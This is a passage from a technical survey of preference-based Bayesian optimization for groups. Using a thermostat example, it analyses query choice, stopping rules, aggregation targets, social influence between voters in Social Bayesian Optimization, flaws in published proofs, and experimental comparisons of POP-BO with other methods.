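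If ratings have noise of scale 0.5, three colleagues would each have to rate the reference temperature about 240 times to estimate all their levels to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, or 60 times to estimate them to within 0.2. Ana would remember yesterday's rating, though, so her errors would hardly be independent. The ratings also have to use the same unit as the comparisons. Rating a second, very different temperature would help, because the comparisons give the utility difference between the two temperatures, which the learner can use to convert the ratings.

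Theory for numerical feedback supports this repair. In *A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations*, Paria, Kandasamy and Póczos (2018) let the learner observe a noisy number for each objective. They prove a regret bound for any rule for combining the objectives that is monotone and doesn't change too abruptly, such as a weighted minimum. The bound holds on average over functions drawn from a Gaussian process. Adachi and colleagues also describe a Gaussian-process version of their model in which agents report utilities directly.

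If the group instead sets everyone's utility at $x_0$ to zero, the bound holds with $\eta_t=0$, but the objective becomes the smallest improvement over $x_0$ among the agents.

### Which pair to compare

Suppose the learner uses the average rule, starts at 22 °C with $B=2$, and asks one colleague per round. We set the threshold to $\beta=0.5$, where Adachi et al. start their tuning, so that a single answer has some effect.

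Before anyone has answered a query, moving from 22 °C to either end of the scale has an optimistic gain of 2.63, the largest available. The learner breaks the tie in favour of 26 °C and asks Ana to compare it with 22 °C. She prefers 22 °C, as she would 77% of the time. Her confidence set now contains only functions that give 22 °C a utility at least 0.26 higher than that of 26 °C.

In round 2 the reference is 26 °C. Ana's answer doesn't limit how much better the coldest setting might be than 26 °C, and Ben and Chloe haven't said anything. The learner therefore moves to 18 °C, with an optimistic gain of 2.83. The group's regret is 0.61 in the first round and 0.80 in the second, and the colleagues have now tried the two worst settings on the scale.

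A valid threshold would lead to the same choices. After Ana's answer, that threshold is about 6.3, but any two functions in the ball differ by at most 2.63 in how well they fit her answer, so it rules out none of them.

For a different aggregation rule, Adachi and colleagues replace the average gain with $\max_f\big(\mathcal A[f(x)]-\mathcal A[f(x'_t)]\big)$. The search must then consider all the agents together, because who is worst off depends on everyone's utilities. Both versions select the new option $x$ with the reference $x'_t$ already fixed. A group that can't stand a day at 18 °C could narrow the temperature range beforehand, but this might exclude the best setting.

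### Whom to ask

The algorithm of Adachi and colleagues puts every vote to all $n$ agents. None of the kernel methods for comparisons described so far has a regret bound for choosing whom to ask about a shared option. Mehta and colleagues come closest, but when the contexts are people, their guarantee covers recommending a separate option to each person.

For the average rule, though, a bound takes only a few lines. After choosing the pair, ask the agent with the largest uncertainty about it:

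$$i_t=\arg\max_i\ s^i_{t-1}(x_t,x'_t).$$

The group's loss is at most $2w_T$ times the average of the agents' uncertainties, which is no larger than the uncertainty of the agent who answers. If agent $i$ answers $T_i$ queries, the one-agent argument limits the sum of its uncertainties in those rounds to $\sqrt{C\,T_i\gamma_T}$. The $T_i$ add up to $T$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz

$$R_T\le 2w_T\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{C\,T_i\gamma_T}\le 2w_T\sqrt{C\,nT\gamma_T}.$$

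The confidence sets remain valid because the choice of agent depends only on earlier answers. Picking an agent at random gives the same bound on expected regret.

| | Everyone answers | The most uncertain agent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in $T$ rounds | $nT$ | $T$ |
| Regret bound after $T$ rounds | $2w_T\sqrt{CT\gamma_T}$ | $2w_T\sqrt{CnT\gamma_T}$ |
| Average loss per round after $M$ answers, at most | $2w\sqrt{Cn\gamma/M}$ | $2w\sqrt{Cn\gamma/M}$ |

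For a fixed number of answers, the two policies have the same bound on the average loss, apart from small differences in $w$ and $\gamma$, but they take different numbers of rounds to collect those answers. The thermostat learner should ask everyone in each round, because a cold day is worse than three short questions. If the options are designs on a screen, a poor one wastes only a few seconds, so the learner can ask one person at a time and choose a new pair after every answer.

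In round 1 of the example, the learner is equally uncertain about all three colleagues and happens to ask Ana. In round 2, with $\lambda=4$, its uncertainty about the preference between 18 and 26 °C is 1.35 for Ana and still 1.41 for Ben and Chloe. The learner asks Chloe, who picks 26 °C, as she would 85% of the time. Ben would have been a poor choice because he likes both temperatures equally and would have answered at random, but the learner couldn't have known that.

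Answers may also differ in price. Zhang, Simeone and Poor (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities*, study a controller that can measure each player's utility cheaply and roughly or expensively and accurately. At each exploration step it picks the option and the accuracy for each player that maximise

$$\frac{\text{information gained about the players' utilities}}{\text{total cost of the measurements}}.$$

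Every player gets some measurement, so the rule decides only how carefully to ask each one. To apply the ratio of information to cost to the thermostat example, we can approximate the information in an answer by $\frac12\ln(1+s^2/4)$. In round 2 this is 0.19 for Ana and 0.20 for the others. If Ben and Chloe are in meetings and their answers have twice the cost, we would ask Ana, because her answer gives 0.19 per unit of cost and theirs give 0.10. The regret bound above doesn't cover choosing queries by this ratio, which could lead us to keep asking a low-cost agent while another's preferences stay unknown.

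With the minimum rule and known levels, the learner can skip querying anyone who certainly isn't the worst off. At 22.5 °C, Ben's utility is 1.94 and the other two each have 0.92. Once it is certain that Ben isn't the worst off there, further answers from him about nearby settings cannot change the decision.

### When to stop

Suppose the colleagues will accept a setting whose average utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For a proposed setting $\hat x$, the learner computes the largest average improvement that the confidence sets still allow,

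$$G_t(\hat x)=\max_x\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{f_i\in C^i_t}\big(f_i(x)-f_i(\hat x)\big),$$

and stops when $G_t(\hat x)\le\varepsilon$. As long as the sets contain the true functions, $\hat x$ is then good enough. The learner may check after every answer without weakening the guarantee, because the sets are valid in all rounds at once. An interval that is valid only at a time fixed in advance would not allow this.

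The rule always stops eventually if the regret bound grows more slowly than $T$. The remaining gap for the option chosen in round $t$ is at most $2w_{t-1}$ times the largest uncertainty for any agent on that round's pair, and this bound must become small in some round.

For $\hat x=22$ °C, the gap is 2.63 at the start, 2.51 after Ana's answer and 2.32 after Chloe's. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner is still far from stopping, although 22 °C is actually within 0.01 of the best average and anything from 20.5 to 23.1 °C would be acceptable. Scaling up the earlier estimate for Ana suggests that the general formula with a valid threshold would take more than 20 million rounds to certify a gap of 0.1. Searching the sets directly should take far fewer rounds, but a real group will probably lose patience and stop first. It can then report $G_t(\hat x)$ as the possible loss.

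Published stopping rules often end one phase of the process rather than all of it. The algorithm of Adachi and colleagues runs for a fixed number of rounds, and its stopping criterion only determines when to switch from private to public votes. Zhang and colleagues take measurements that use little of the budget until the information gained per unit of budget falls below $1/\sqrt{\Lambda}$, where $\Lambda$ is the budget left at the start of the phase. They then evaluate one option at full accuracy and start a new phase, repeating this until the budget runs out. This rule suits a fixed budget, but it doesn't measure how good the group's current choice is.

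### Other things a group might want

Cumulative regret under a fixed rule assumes that the group has already agreed on how to weight its members and will accept a single option. Other targets drop one of these assumptions, and several also avoid the problem with levels.

| Target | Question it answers | Do the agents' levels matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, average rule | Which option has the highest total utility? | No |
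| Regret, minimum rule | Which option is best for whoever is worst off? | Yes |
| Regret over random weightings | Which short list will serve us well, whatever weights we settle on? | Not for weighted sums |
| Pareto regret | Is there a change that would benefit everyone? | No |
| Closeness to a Nash equilibrium | Would anyone want to change the part they control? | No |

Paria and colleagues draw a weighting $\theta$ at random in each round and choose the option with the best optimistic score under it. They judge the set $X_T$ of all options tried so far by

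$$\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\max_{x}\mathcal A_\theta[u(x)]-\max_{x\in X_T}\mathcal A_\theta[u(x)]\Big],$$

so each weighting may pick its own favourite from the list. Suppose the thermostat's weighting is equally likely to put all the weight on Ana, Ben or Chloe. The list of 20, 22 and 25 °C then has no regret at all, while 22 °C alone has 0.71, even though it is almost ideal under the average rule. This target suits a group that will argue about weights later, or a chemist who wants several candidate drugs with different balances of potency and toxicity. It is the wrong one for choosing tonight's temperature.

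Their bound on cumulative regret over $T$ rounds, for $n$ objectives and $d$-dimensional options, is of order $Ln\sqrt{d\,T\gamma_T\ln T}$, where $L$ measures how much a change in one objective can change the score. For the plain average, $L=1/n$, so the factor $n$ cancels, which agrees with the bound above. The argument for the average rule also applies to comparisons that use a different weighted sum in each round, provided the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted minimum again requires the levels.

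Pareto regret asks for less. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option makes somebody better off without making anyone worse off. One way to measure how far $x$ falls short is

$$P(x)=\max_{x'}\min_i\big(u_i(x')-u_i(x)\big),$$

the largest gain that the group could give to every member at once. At 26 °C it is 0.15, because a move to 24.4 °C would benefit each colleague by at least that much. It is zero everywhere from 20 to 25 °C, including at 25 °C, where the average utility is 0.38 below its maximum. So a learner could have no Pareto regret and still leave Ana too hot, or Chloe too cold, for good.

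Paria and colleagues define Pareto optimality but do not bound $P(x_t)$. The bound for the average rule also applies to it, because the smallest of several gains is never larger than their average. $P(x_t)$ is therefore at most the group's loss in round $t$ under the average rule, so a learner with no regret under that rule has no Pareto regret either.

A Nash equilibrium matters when the agents can act on their own. Zhang and colleagues have in mind telecom networks, where one application saves energy by switching off transmitters and another needs them on for speed. Player $i$ controls a part $x_i$ of the option, and its *dissatisfaction* is what it could gain by changing that part alone:

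$$D_i(x)=\max_{x_i'}u_i(x_i',x_{-i})-u_i(x).$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is everything the other players control. At a pure Nash equilibrium every $D_i$ is zero. Such an equilibrium may not exist, so the aim is to make the largest dissatisfaction as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues report that, if the utilities have bounded norm, regret per unit of budget tends to zero as the budget grows.

Suppose the office had two radiators whose settings add up to the room temperature. Ana can set hers from 9 to 11, and Chloe can set hers from 9 to 15. To reach 21.6 °C, the learner could recommend 9 for Ana's and 12.6 for Chloe's. Chloe would then raise her utility by 1.29 by turning hers up to 15, while Ana could not turn hers any lower. The only equilibrium is 24 °C, where the group loses 0.21 a day compared with the best average. Whether to recommend 21.6 or 24 °C depends on whether Chloe will keep her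 radiator at 12.6.

Zhang and colleagues use numerical measurements, but their target, dissatisfaction, also suits comparisons because it is a difference between two utilities of the same player. The learner would ask Chloe whether she prefers her radiator at 12.6 or at 15 while Ana's stays at 9, and would not need to compare Chloe's comfort with Ana's.

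## Learning when agents influence one another's answers

The bounds so far assume that each agent's answers depend only on that agent's own utility. But if Chloe runs the office and the colleagues vote by a show of hands, Ana may vote for a warmer room than she wants. Adachi and colleagues designed Social Bayesian Optimization for this situation. It combines public votes, which are easy to collect but open to influence, with private votes, such as one-to-one interviews, which are free of influence but take more work to collect.

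### Public utilities as mixtures

In the model of Adachi and colleagues, agent $i$ votes in public as if its utility were a weighted average of everybody's:

$$v_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,u_j(x),\qquad A_{ij}>0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}=1 .$$

In matrix form this is $v=Au$, where $A$ is the influence matrix. Private answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with $u_i$, and public answers follow it with $v_i$. Suppose that the office has

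$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1&0.5\\0.1&0.4&0.5\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe. In private, Ana picks 20 °C over 22 °C 69% of the time. In public she does so 49% of the time. The three public utility functions peak between 23.6 and 24.8 °C, so the colleagues appear to agree.

A learner that treats these votes as the agents' own preferences and applies the average rule maximises $0.2u_1+0.2u_2+0.6u_3$, because the columns of $A$ have averages 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. It chooses 24.5 °C instead of 21.6 °C and loses 0.29 a day. More public votes don't reduce this loss, because the learner is estimating the wrong function.

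Influence can lead the group to a setting that suits Chloe too well, but not to one where another setting would suit everybody better. If everybody privately prefers $x$ to $y$, every public utility also ranks $x$ above $y$, because the weights are positive. Adachi and colleagues use this to prove that every option that is Pareto optimal for the public utilities is also Pareto optimal for the private ones.

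If the learner knows $A$ and the matrix has an inverse, it can recover the private utilities from $u=A^{-1}v$. In the office, the average private utility is

$$0.78\,v_1+0.78\,v_2-0.56\,v_3 .$$

Chloe's public votes get a negative weight because Ana's and Ben's votes already contain so much of her opinion. The correction also magnifies noise. If the errors in the three estimates are independent and equally large, the learner needs about 4.6 times as many public votes as private ones to estimate the average as accurately. Even with $A$ known, then, public votes are worth collecting only if the learner can get more than about five of them in place of each private vote.

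The matrix acts on utilities, not votes, so the model can be wrong when people see how others vote. Suppose Ana copies Chloe's vote half the time and otherwise decides for herself. Asked to choose between 20 and 25 °C, she picks 20 °C with probability 0.44 if Chloe has voted for 25 °C and 0.94 if Chloe has voted for 20 °C. No single public utility gives both probabilities, so the likelihood is wrong and the confidence sets lose their guarantee. Having everyone vote at the same time avoids this problem.

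### No aggregation rule is immune

Adachi and colleagues call an aggregation rule *groupthink-proof* if it picks the same option from $v$ as from $u$, whatever the influence matrix. They prove that no rule has this property unless all the agents share a favourite option.

In their proof, every row of $A$ puts all its weight on agent $i$, so all $n$ public utilities equal $u_i$. Any rule whose weights add up to one then gives $u_i(x)$ as the group's utility and picks agent $i$'s favourite option, $x^*$. A groupthink-proof rule would have to pick the same option from the private utilities. Repeating the argument for each agent shows that $x^*$ is everybody's favourite.

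The model requires $A_{ij}>0$, however, and these matrices are full of zeros. Matrices close to them repair the proof. Let every row put weight $1-\varepsilon$ on agent $i$ and spread the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally over all the agents, including $i$. All the public utilities then equal $(1-\varepsilon)u_i+\varepsilon\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average private utility. A groupthink-proof rule must still pick $x^*$, so for every option $x$ and every $\varepsilon>0$

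$$(1-\varepsilon)\,u_i(x^*)+\varepsilon\,\bar u(x^*)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,u_i(x)+\varepsilon\,\bar u(x).$$

Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives $u_i(x^*)\ge u_i(x)$. This holds for each agent, so the theorem is correct as stated.

It requires influence that can come arbitrarily close to dictatorship. Suppose every entry of $A$ is at least 0.01 and three options give two agents utilities $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.995,0.995)$. The agents have different favourites, yet the average rule picks the third option under any allowed influence, because neither of the others can score above 0.99. A group with a compromise that is nearly ideal for everyone may therefore be safe.

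The theorem assumes that the rule is given $v$ exactly, so the difficulty comes from not knowing $A$, not from noise. The public votes in the office would look the same if nobody influenced anybody and all three colleagues really liked about 24 °C. Some private votes are needed to tell these cases apart.

### The prior and the joint confidence set

The learner starts with a prior on $A$:

$$p(A)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-\xi\|A\|_F^2\big)\prod_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Dirichlet}(A_i;\kappa),\qquad \min_{i,j}A_{ij}>\delta_A .$$

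The Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add to one, here the rows $A_i$. Its density is constant when $\kappa=1$. $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Adachi and colleagues set the floor $\delta_A$ to 0.01.

The exponential term is meant to encourage invertible matrices, but it does the opposite. Among matrices whose rows add up to one, the sum of squares is smallest when every entry is $1/n$. All agents then have the same public utility, and nobody could recover the private ones. A prior that favoured large diagonal entries would work better.

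The listed settings also give $\kappa=0.89$ for three agents, although the proofs require a value above 1. If the listed formula for $\xi$ means $1/(2\delta_A^2n^2)$, then $\xi$ is 556, and the prior density of the uniform matrix is $e^{278}$ times that of the office's matrix. No realistic number of votes could outweigh that prior. The theory requires $\xi$ below $1/(2n^2)$, or 0.056 here, which makes the prior nearly flat.

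The joint confidence set contains triples $(u,A,v)$ instead of single functions. With $\ell^{\text{priv}}$ and $\ell^{\text{pub}}$ for the log-likelihoods of the two kinds of vote, let

$$\mathcal L_t(u,A,v)=\ell^{\text{priv}}_t(u)+\ell^{\text{pub}}_t(v)+\ln p(A).$$

The set contains every triple that satisfies $v=Au$ and the norm bounds and whose $\mathcal L_t$ is within $\beta_t$ of the maximum. The constraint $v=Au$ lets the learner use public votes to learn about private utilities. When the learner knows $A$ fairly accurately, narrowing the range for $v$ also narrows the range for $u$.

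The threshold comes from the same Azuma–Hoeffding argument as the one of Xu and colleagues. For $m$ votes of the whole group, public and private together, it is

$$\beta_t=nC\varepsilon m+8nB\sqrt{m\ln\frac{\pi^2m^2N(\varepsilon)}{6\delta}} .$$

The threshold $\beta_t$ is just as loose. The log-likelihoods of two triples can differ by at most $2Bnm$, so the votes alone cannot exclude any triple until there are about 230 of them, even with $N=1$. The proof also leaves out the prior. The true triple might score below the best-fitting one partly because $p(A)$ is low at the true matrix, and $\beta_t$ does not include a term for this. The omission is minor with a nearly flat prior, but it would be serious with $\xi=556$.

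The averaged threshold derived earlier for a single agent solves both problems. Each $v_i$ is a weighted average of functions with norm at most $B$, so its norm is also at most $B$. The learner can build a separate confidence set for each of the $2n$ functions at level $\delta/(2n)$, then keep only the triples with $v=Au$. For the three colleagues, with $B=1.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and 30 answers of each kind from each, every threshold is at most 12.0. This guarantee holds without a prior on $A$.

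### When to ask in private

Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. Choose the option $x_t$ with the largest optimistic gain over the previous one, as before, but search over the triples in the joint confidence set.
2. Hold a public vote on $x_t$ against $x_{t-1}$ and update the set.
3. Compute $w^u_t$, which measures how widely the private utility differences for this pair still vary within the set, and $w^v_t$, the same quantity for the public ones.
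4. Hold a private vote on the same pair if
$$w^u_t\ \ge\ \max\big\{t^{-q/4},\,w^v_t\big\}.$$

The facilitator chooses $q$, a number between 0 and 1. The learner repeats the test in every round, so private votes become rarer but may resume when the learner reaches an unfamiliar pair.

The threshold above matches the published table of bounds. The proof in the appendix instead uses $t^{-q}$, which gives regret of order $T^{1-q}$ and $T^{4q}$ private votes, rather than $T^{1-q/4}$ and $T^q$. Replacing $q$ by $q/4$ in the appendix's version gives the version above, so both theorems can stand, but anyone implementing the method needs to know which version is meant. With $q=\frac12$, the setting in the experiments, the threshold after 1,000 rounds is 0.42 in the version above and 0.03 in the appendix's. The appendix's bound on private votes is then of order $T^2$, which places no effective limit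 on them over $T$ rounds.

### The three bounds

The regret proof splits the rounds into those with a private vote and those without. As in the one-agent proof, the loss in any round is at most a constant times the width $w^u_t$. In rounds with a private vote, the usual information-gain argument limits the sum of these widths. In the other rounds the test has failed, so $w^u_t$ is below either $t^{-q/4}$ or $w^v_t$. The terms $t^{-q/4}$ add up to order $T^{1-q/4}$, and the sum of the terms $w^v_t$ is limited because every round includes a public vote.

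Let $Q$ be the number of private votes. Each takes place when $w^u_t$ is at least $T^{-q/4}$, while the sum of these widths is at most of order $\sqrt{\beta\gamma_T Q}$, with $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{Q\ln(TN/\delta)}$. Therefore

$$Q\,T^{-q/4}\ \lesssim\ Q^{3/4}\sqrt{\gamma_T}\,\Big(\ln\frac{TN}{\delta}\Big)^{1/4}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
Q\ \lesssim\ T^{q}\,\gamma_T^2\,\ln\frac{TN}{\delta}.$$

The table gives the bounds for the average rule. For rules close to the minimum, the proof also needs the assumption about levels, which does not always hold. The last column ignores all constants and uses $T=1{,}000$, three agents, two-dimensional options, a squared-exponential kernel and $q=\frac12$.

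| Scheme | Regret, order of | Private votes, order of | Regret bound at $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private votes only | $\sqrt{\beta^u\gamma^uT}$ | $T$ | 13,800 |
| Public votes only, $A$ known and invertible | $n\sqrt{\beta^v\gamma^vT}$ | 0 | 41,300 |
| Both, $A$ unknown but identifiable | $T^{1-q/4}+\sqrt{(\beta^u\gamma^u+\beta^v\gamma^v)T}$ | $T^q\gamma_T^2\ln(TN/\delta)$ | 14,200 |

With a norm bound of 1.5, the regret in each round is at most 3, so the total over 1,000 rounds is at most 3,000. Every entry in the last column exceeds this maximum. The bound on the number of private votes is about $10^9$, although the process can hold at most 1,000 of them. This bound falls below one private vote per round only after about $10^{34}$ rounds.

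A larger $q$ lowers the threshold, so the learner holds more private votes and makes fewer decisions on poor information. Ignoring logarithmic factors, raising $q$ from ¼ to ½ at $T=1{,}000$ lowers the term $T^{1-q/4}$ from 649 to 422 and raises $T^q$ from 6 to 32. The other regret term is 13,800 and does not depend on $q$, so the choice of $q$ hardly affects the total bound at this horizon.

Matérn kernels allow a narrower range of $q$ than Adachi and colleagues claim. They state that both bounds grow more slowly than $T$ for every $q$ between 0 and 1. But with $\nu=5/2$ and one-dimensional options, their own estimates give $T^{q+0.97}$ private votes, so $q$ would have to be below 0.03. Sharper estimates of the information gain and the covering number raise this limit to one third, which is still below the value of $q$ they use.

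The factor $n$ for a known matrix rests on a lemma which says that $\|A^{-1}\|$, the most that the inverse can magnify an error, is at most $n$. The paper's own example contradicts it. Its two agents, an influencer and a follower, have the rows $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.6,0.4)$, and

$$A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.33&-0.33\\-2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

has norm 3.76, not 2 or less. The office matrix has an inverse of norm 3.86 against a supposed limit of 3. In fact no limit depends on $n$ alone: the rows $(0.51,0.49)$ and $(0.49,0.51)$ give a norm of 50. The proof treats $A$ as symmetric in one place and merely asserts the key inequality in another. The regret bound for a known matrix survives with $\|A^{-1}\|$ in place of $n$, and its growth in $T$ stays the same. But the constant can be very large when the agents' public opinions are nearly identical. The other two rows of the table do not use the lemma.

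### What an asymptotic guarantee still tells us

An office cannot use the bounds to decide how many interviews to hold, but they do distinguish methods that eventually find the right setting from methods that never do. A learner that treats public votes as accurate loses 0.29 a day forever, whereas the average loss under dual voting tends to zero for any matrix. For the one-dimensional thermostat, again ignoring constants, the bound guarantees that dual voting has the lower average loss after about 65 billion rounds, though in practice this could happen within weeks.

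The theorem also doesn't show whether public votes reduce the number of private votes needed. Its proof never uses the equation $v=Au$, so a learner that kept unrelated confidence sets for $u$ and $v$ would get the same regret bound and the same limit on private votes, even if every public vote were a coin toss. The proof shows only that we can stop asking people about a pair of options once we know enough about it. The benefit of modelling the influence has to come from the narrower joint confidence set, and the evidence for that benefit is experimental.

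The averaged threshold lowers the number of private votes, because $\beta$ no longer grows like $\sqrt Q$. The same steps give $T^{q/2}\gamma_T^2$ private votes, apart from the factor $\kappa$, with the same term $T^{1-q/4}$ in the regret. At $T=1{,}000$ the number is about 600,000 instead of $10^9$, which is still useless as a forecast.

### Can the learner find the matrix?

Adachi and colleagues call $A$ identifiable if different matrices always produce different public utilities. They show that this holds if the list of private utility vectors at the tested options has full rank, given exact values of $u$ and $v$. Votes supply only differences, but the rows of $A$ add up to one, which makes up for it. For a question comparing $x$ with $x'$,

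$$v_i(x)-v_i(x')=\sum_j A_{ij}\big(u_j(x)-u_j(x')\big).$$

Each row has $n-1$ unknowns, so $n-1$ questions suffice if the agents' private differences are varied enough. For the three colleagues, the two questions "20 or 22 °C?" and "22 or 25 °C?" determine the whole matrix, given unlimited public and private answers. The arbitrary constant in each agent's utility has no effect because it cancels on both sides.

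The learner can't learn anything about influence from questions on which everybody agrees equally strongly. And if Ana and Ben had the same tastes, the learner could find only the sum of the weights Chloe gives them, not which of them she listens to.

Influence can also look like similarity when only public votes are observed. Suppose the private utilities of the influencer and the follower are independent draws from the same Gaussian process. Their public utilities then have a correlation of 0.89. A joint model of several agents, fitted to these votes, would estimate very similar tastes for the two and use the influencer's answers to fill gaps in the follower's data.

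Requiring rows to add up to one also assumes that people answer equally consistently in both settings. If Ana thinks harder in an interview than in a meeting, her private utilities look larger than her public ones for a reason unrelated to Chloe. With one more question than the minimum, the learner could estimate the row sums instead of assuming they equal one, and a sum far from one would be a sign that the assumption may not hold.

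Suppose Ana and Chloe are the only agents, Ana gives 0.4 of the weight to herself and 0.6 to Chloe, and the only question is "20 or 25 °C?". To estimate Ana's weight to within 0.1 at two standard errors, the learner needs about 240 public answers from Ana and 240 private answers from each agent. This is ten times as many as it needed to find out that Ana prefers 20 to 22 °C. Learning the matrix is worthwhile when there are many options to compare, because the learner can then use the same few weights to correct the public votes on all of them.

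Adachi and colleagues argue that the matrix $A$ is easier to learn than the utilities. After $Q$ private votes, their bound on the error in $A$ is of order $1/\sqrt{2Q}$, and their bound on the error in a utility difference is of order $Q^{-1/4}$. The proof doesn't establish that $A$ is easier to learn, though this may be true, since $A$ contains only $n(n-1)$ unknown numbers.

The proof uses *strong convexity*, meaning that the loss rises at least as fast as $\frac m2\|\hat A-A\|^2$ as the estimate $\hat A$ moves away from the true $A$. A bound on the excess loss must therefore be divided by $m$ to bound the squared error, but the proof multiplies by $m$ instead. With the paper's choice of $m=1/n^2$, the corrected bound is of order $n^2/\sqrt Q$, which for three agents is about 13 times the printed bound.

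A deeper problem is that $m$ comes from the prior, which has the same curvature whether or not the votes carry any information about $A$. The argument would therefore "identify" the matrix even for agents with identical tastes. The slow rate for the utilities comes from the loose threshold. With the averaged threshold and a squared-exponential kernel, the typical error in the utility differences that the learner asks about also falls like $1/\sqrt Q$, up to logarithmic factors. Adachi and colleagues justify $q=\frac12$ by comparing the rates, so that choice is best regarded as a rule of thumb, though the regret bounds do not depend on it.

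### Searching over the matrix and the utilities together

To run the algorithm, the learner has to maximise over $A$ and $u$ jointly. Adachi and colleagues state that this problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the global optimum. In their proof, they correctly check the curvature in $A$ with $u$ fixed and in $u$ with $A$ fixed, but this doesn't imply that the problem is convex in $A$ and $u$ jointly.

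The loss is not jointly convex in the weights and utilities, as an example with one agent's weight $a$ and one utility difference $d$ shows. A public answer in favour of the better option contributes a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-ad})$. This loss is 0.693 at $(a,d)=(0.1,0)$ and 0.153 at $(0.9,2)$. At the midpoint, $(0.5,1)$, it is 0.474, which exceeds the average of the two, 0.423, whereas a convex function's value at the midpoint cannot exceed that average. Treating $v$ as a separate variable makes the loss convex in $v$, but the constraint $v=Au$ is not convex because it contains the same products of weights and utilities.

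A solver may therefore stop at a local optimum, and the consequences depend on what it was computing. If it misses the best-fitting triple, the learner's benchmark is too low and the confidence set is larger than necessary, which is safe. If it underestimates the optimistic gain, the first step of the regret proof fails. If it underestimates $w^u_t$, the learner may stop private voting too early, before it has accurately estimated how much Chloe influences Ana's public vote. The regret theorem assumes exact maximisation, so it doesn't fully cover the software.

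For the average rule, the problem is convex once $A$ is fixed. With two agents the matrix has only two unknowns, so the learner could solve one convex problem for each point on a grid of matrices. With three agents it has six unknowns, and several random starts are probably more practical than a grid. For the other Gini rules, the optimistic gain is a difference of two concave functions, so the search can have local optima even when $A$ is known.

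### Is influence always distortion?

The method treats the private vote as an agent's true preference and the public vote as a distorted version of it. This is reasonable if Ana raises her hand to please her manager, but less so if she raises it because Chloe has pointed out that the pipes freeze when the office is kept at 18 °C.

Adachi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a reversed version, in which $v$ is what the group should maximise and $u$ is the easily collected first impression. Their example is peer review, where reviewers first write separate reports and then correct one another's misunderstandings in discussion. The learner no longer has to invert $A$, since it can compute $v=Au$ directly. The objective also changes, so under the average rule the office would now be right to choose 24.5 °C, which gives Chloe three times as much weight as Ana or Ben.

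Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the question has a right answer. *Opinion optimization and the wisdom of crowds in social networks* (Tian, 2025) considers a group whose members estimate an unknown quantity, and aims to reduce the error of the collective estimate by adjusting how susceptible each member is to influence. The solution is an optimal distribution of social power, so influence should be allocated well but not necessarily removed.

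With the office matrix, discussion can make the group's average estimate more or less accurate. Suppose the colleagues are estimating next winter's heating bill, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. After the discussion, the standard deviation falls to 0.65 for Ana and Ben and 0.81 for Chloe, so everyone is more accurate. But the error of the group's average rises from 0.58 to 0.66, because Chloe's initial error now counts three times as much as Ana's or Ben's. If Chloe is the expert, with an initial error of 0.4, the discussion lowers the error of the average from 0.49 to 0.37. Discussion makes the average more accurate when Chloe's initial error is less than about three quarters of the others'.

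Comfort has no such external answer, so a manager's extra weight there looks like distortion. Many group decisions involve both kinds of question, which cannot be separated using the votes because the same influence matrix describes persuasion and pressure. The linear model also leaves out some effects of discussion, because it always places a public utility between the lowest and highest private ones. If the three colleagues each know of a different drawback of an option, then after comparing notes they should all rate it lower than any of them did before, which no influence matrix allows.

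A second private vote after the discussion would help distinguish persuasion from pressure. Ana's private answers will have moved towards her public ones if Chloe's argument convinced her, and stayed where they were if she was only being polite.

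## What the experiments found

The regret bounds become informative only after thousands or billions of questions, so we need experiments to learn how well the methods work with the few dozen that people might answer. The main experiments come from the four papers on POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF and Social Bayesian Optimization. In all four, a program generates every answer with the Bradley–Terry model, using utilities that the researchers supply. The language-model experiments described earlier used comparisons by real raters, but these came from a fixed dataset, and no learner chose questions for a particular group.

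### One agent and a few dozen questions

Xu and colleagues compared POP-BO with three earlier methods that have no regret bound. Dueling Thompson sampling looks for an option that probably beats most of the others. A skew-Gaussian-process method draws random functions that agree with all past answers. The third method, qEUBO, picks the pair whose better option has the highest expected utility.

Xu and colleagues drew 30 utility functions from a Gaussian process and ran each method for 40 steps. POP-BO had the lowest cumulative regret, and qEUBO had more than 2.5 times as much. However, qEUBO recommended a slightly better option at the end. POP-BO overtook it only when they replaced the recommendation rule that has a guarantee with one that reports the peak of the best-fitting function. POP-BO needed 9% of the computing time of dueling Thompson sampling, compared with 21% for qEUBO and 7%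 for the skew-Gaussian-process method.

The conditions favoured the learner, which knew the true length-scale and had a norm bound 1.1 times the true norm. The functions also had a standard deviation of 3, so the utilities of two distant options typically differed by about 2.9. At that difference, the agent picks the better option 95% of the time, whereas Ana picks 20 over 22 °C only 69% of the time.

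The next experiment used seven standard test functions, each divided by its standard deviation, with 30 steps and 30 random starting points. The table shows how far, on average, the final recommendation fell short of the optimum.

| Function | POP-BO | qEUBO | Skew Gaussian process | Dueling Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Branin | 0.31 | 0.71 | 2.20 | 1.35 |
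| Bukin | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 2.47 |
| Cross-in-Tray | 1.38 | 2.03 | 1.79 | 3.58 |
| Eggholder | 1.83 | 3.11 | 1.87 | 3.08 |
| Hölder table | 1.22 | 3.20 | 1.56 | 3.21 |
| Levy13 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 2.36 |

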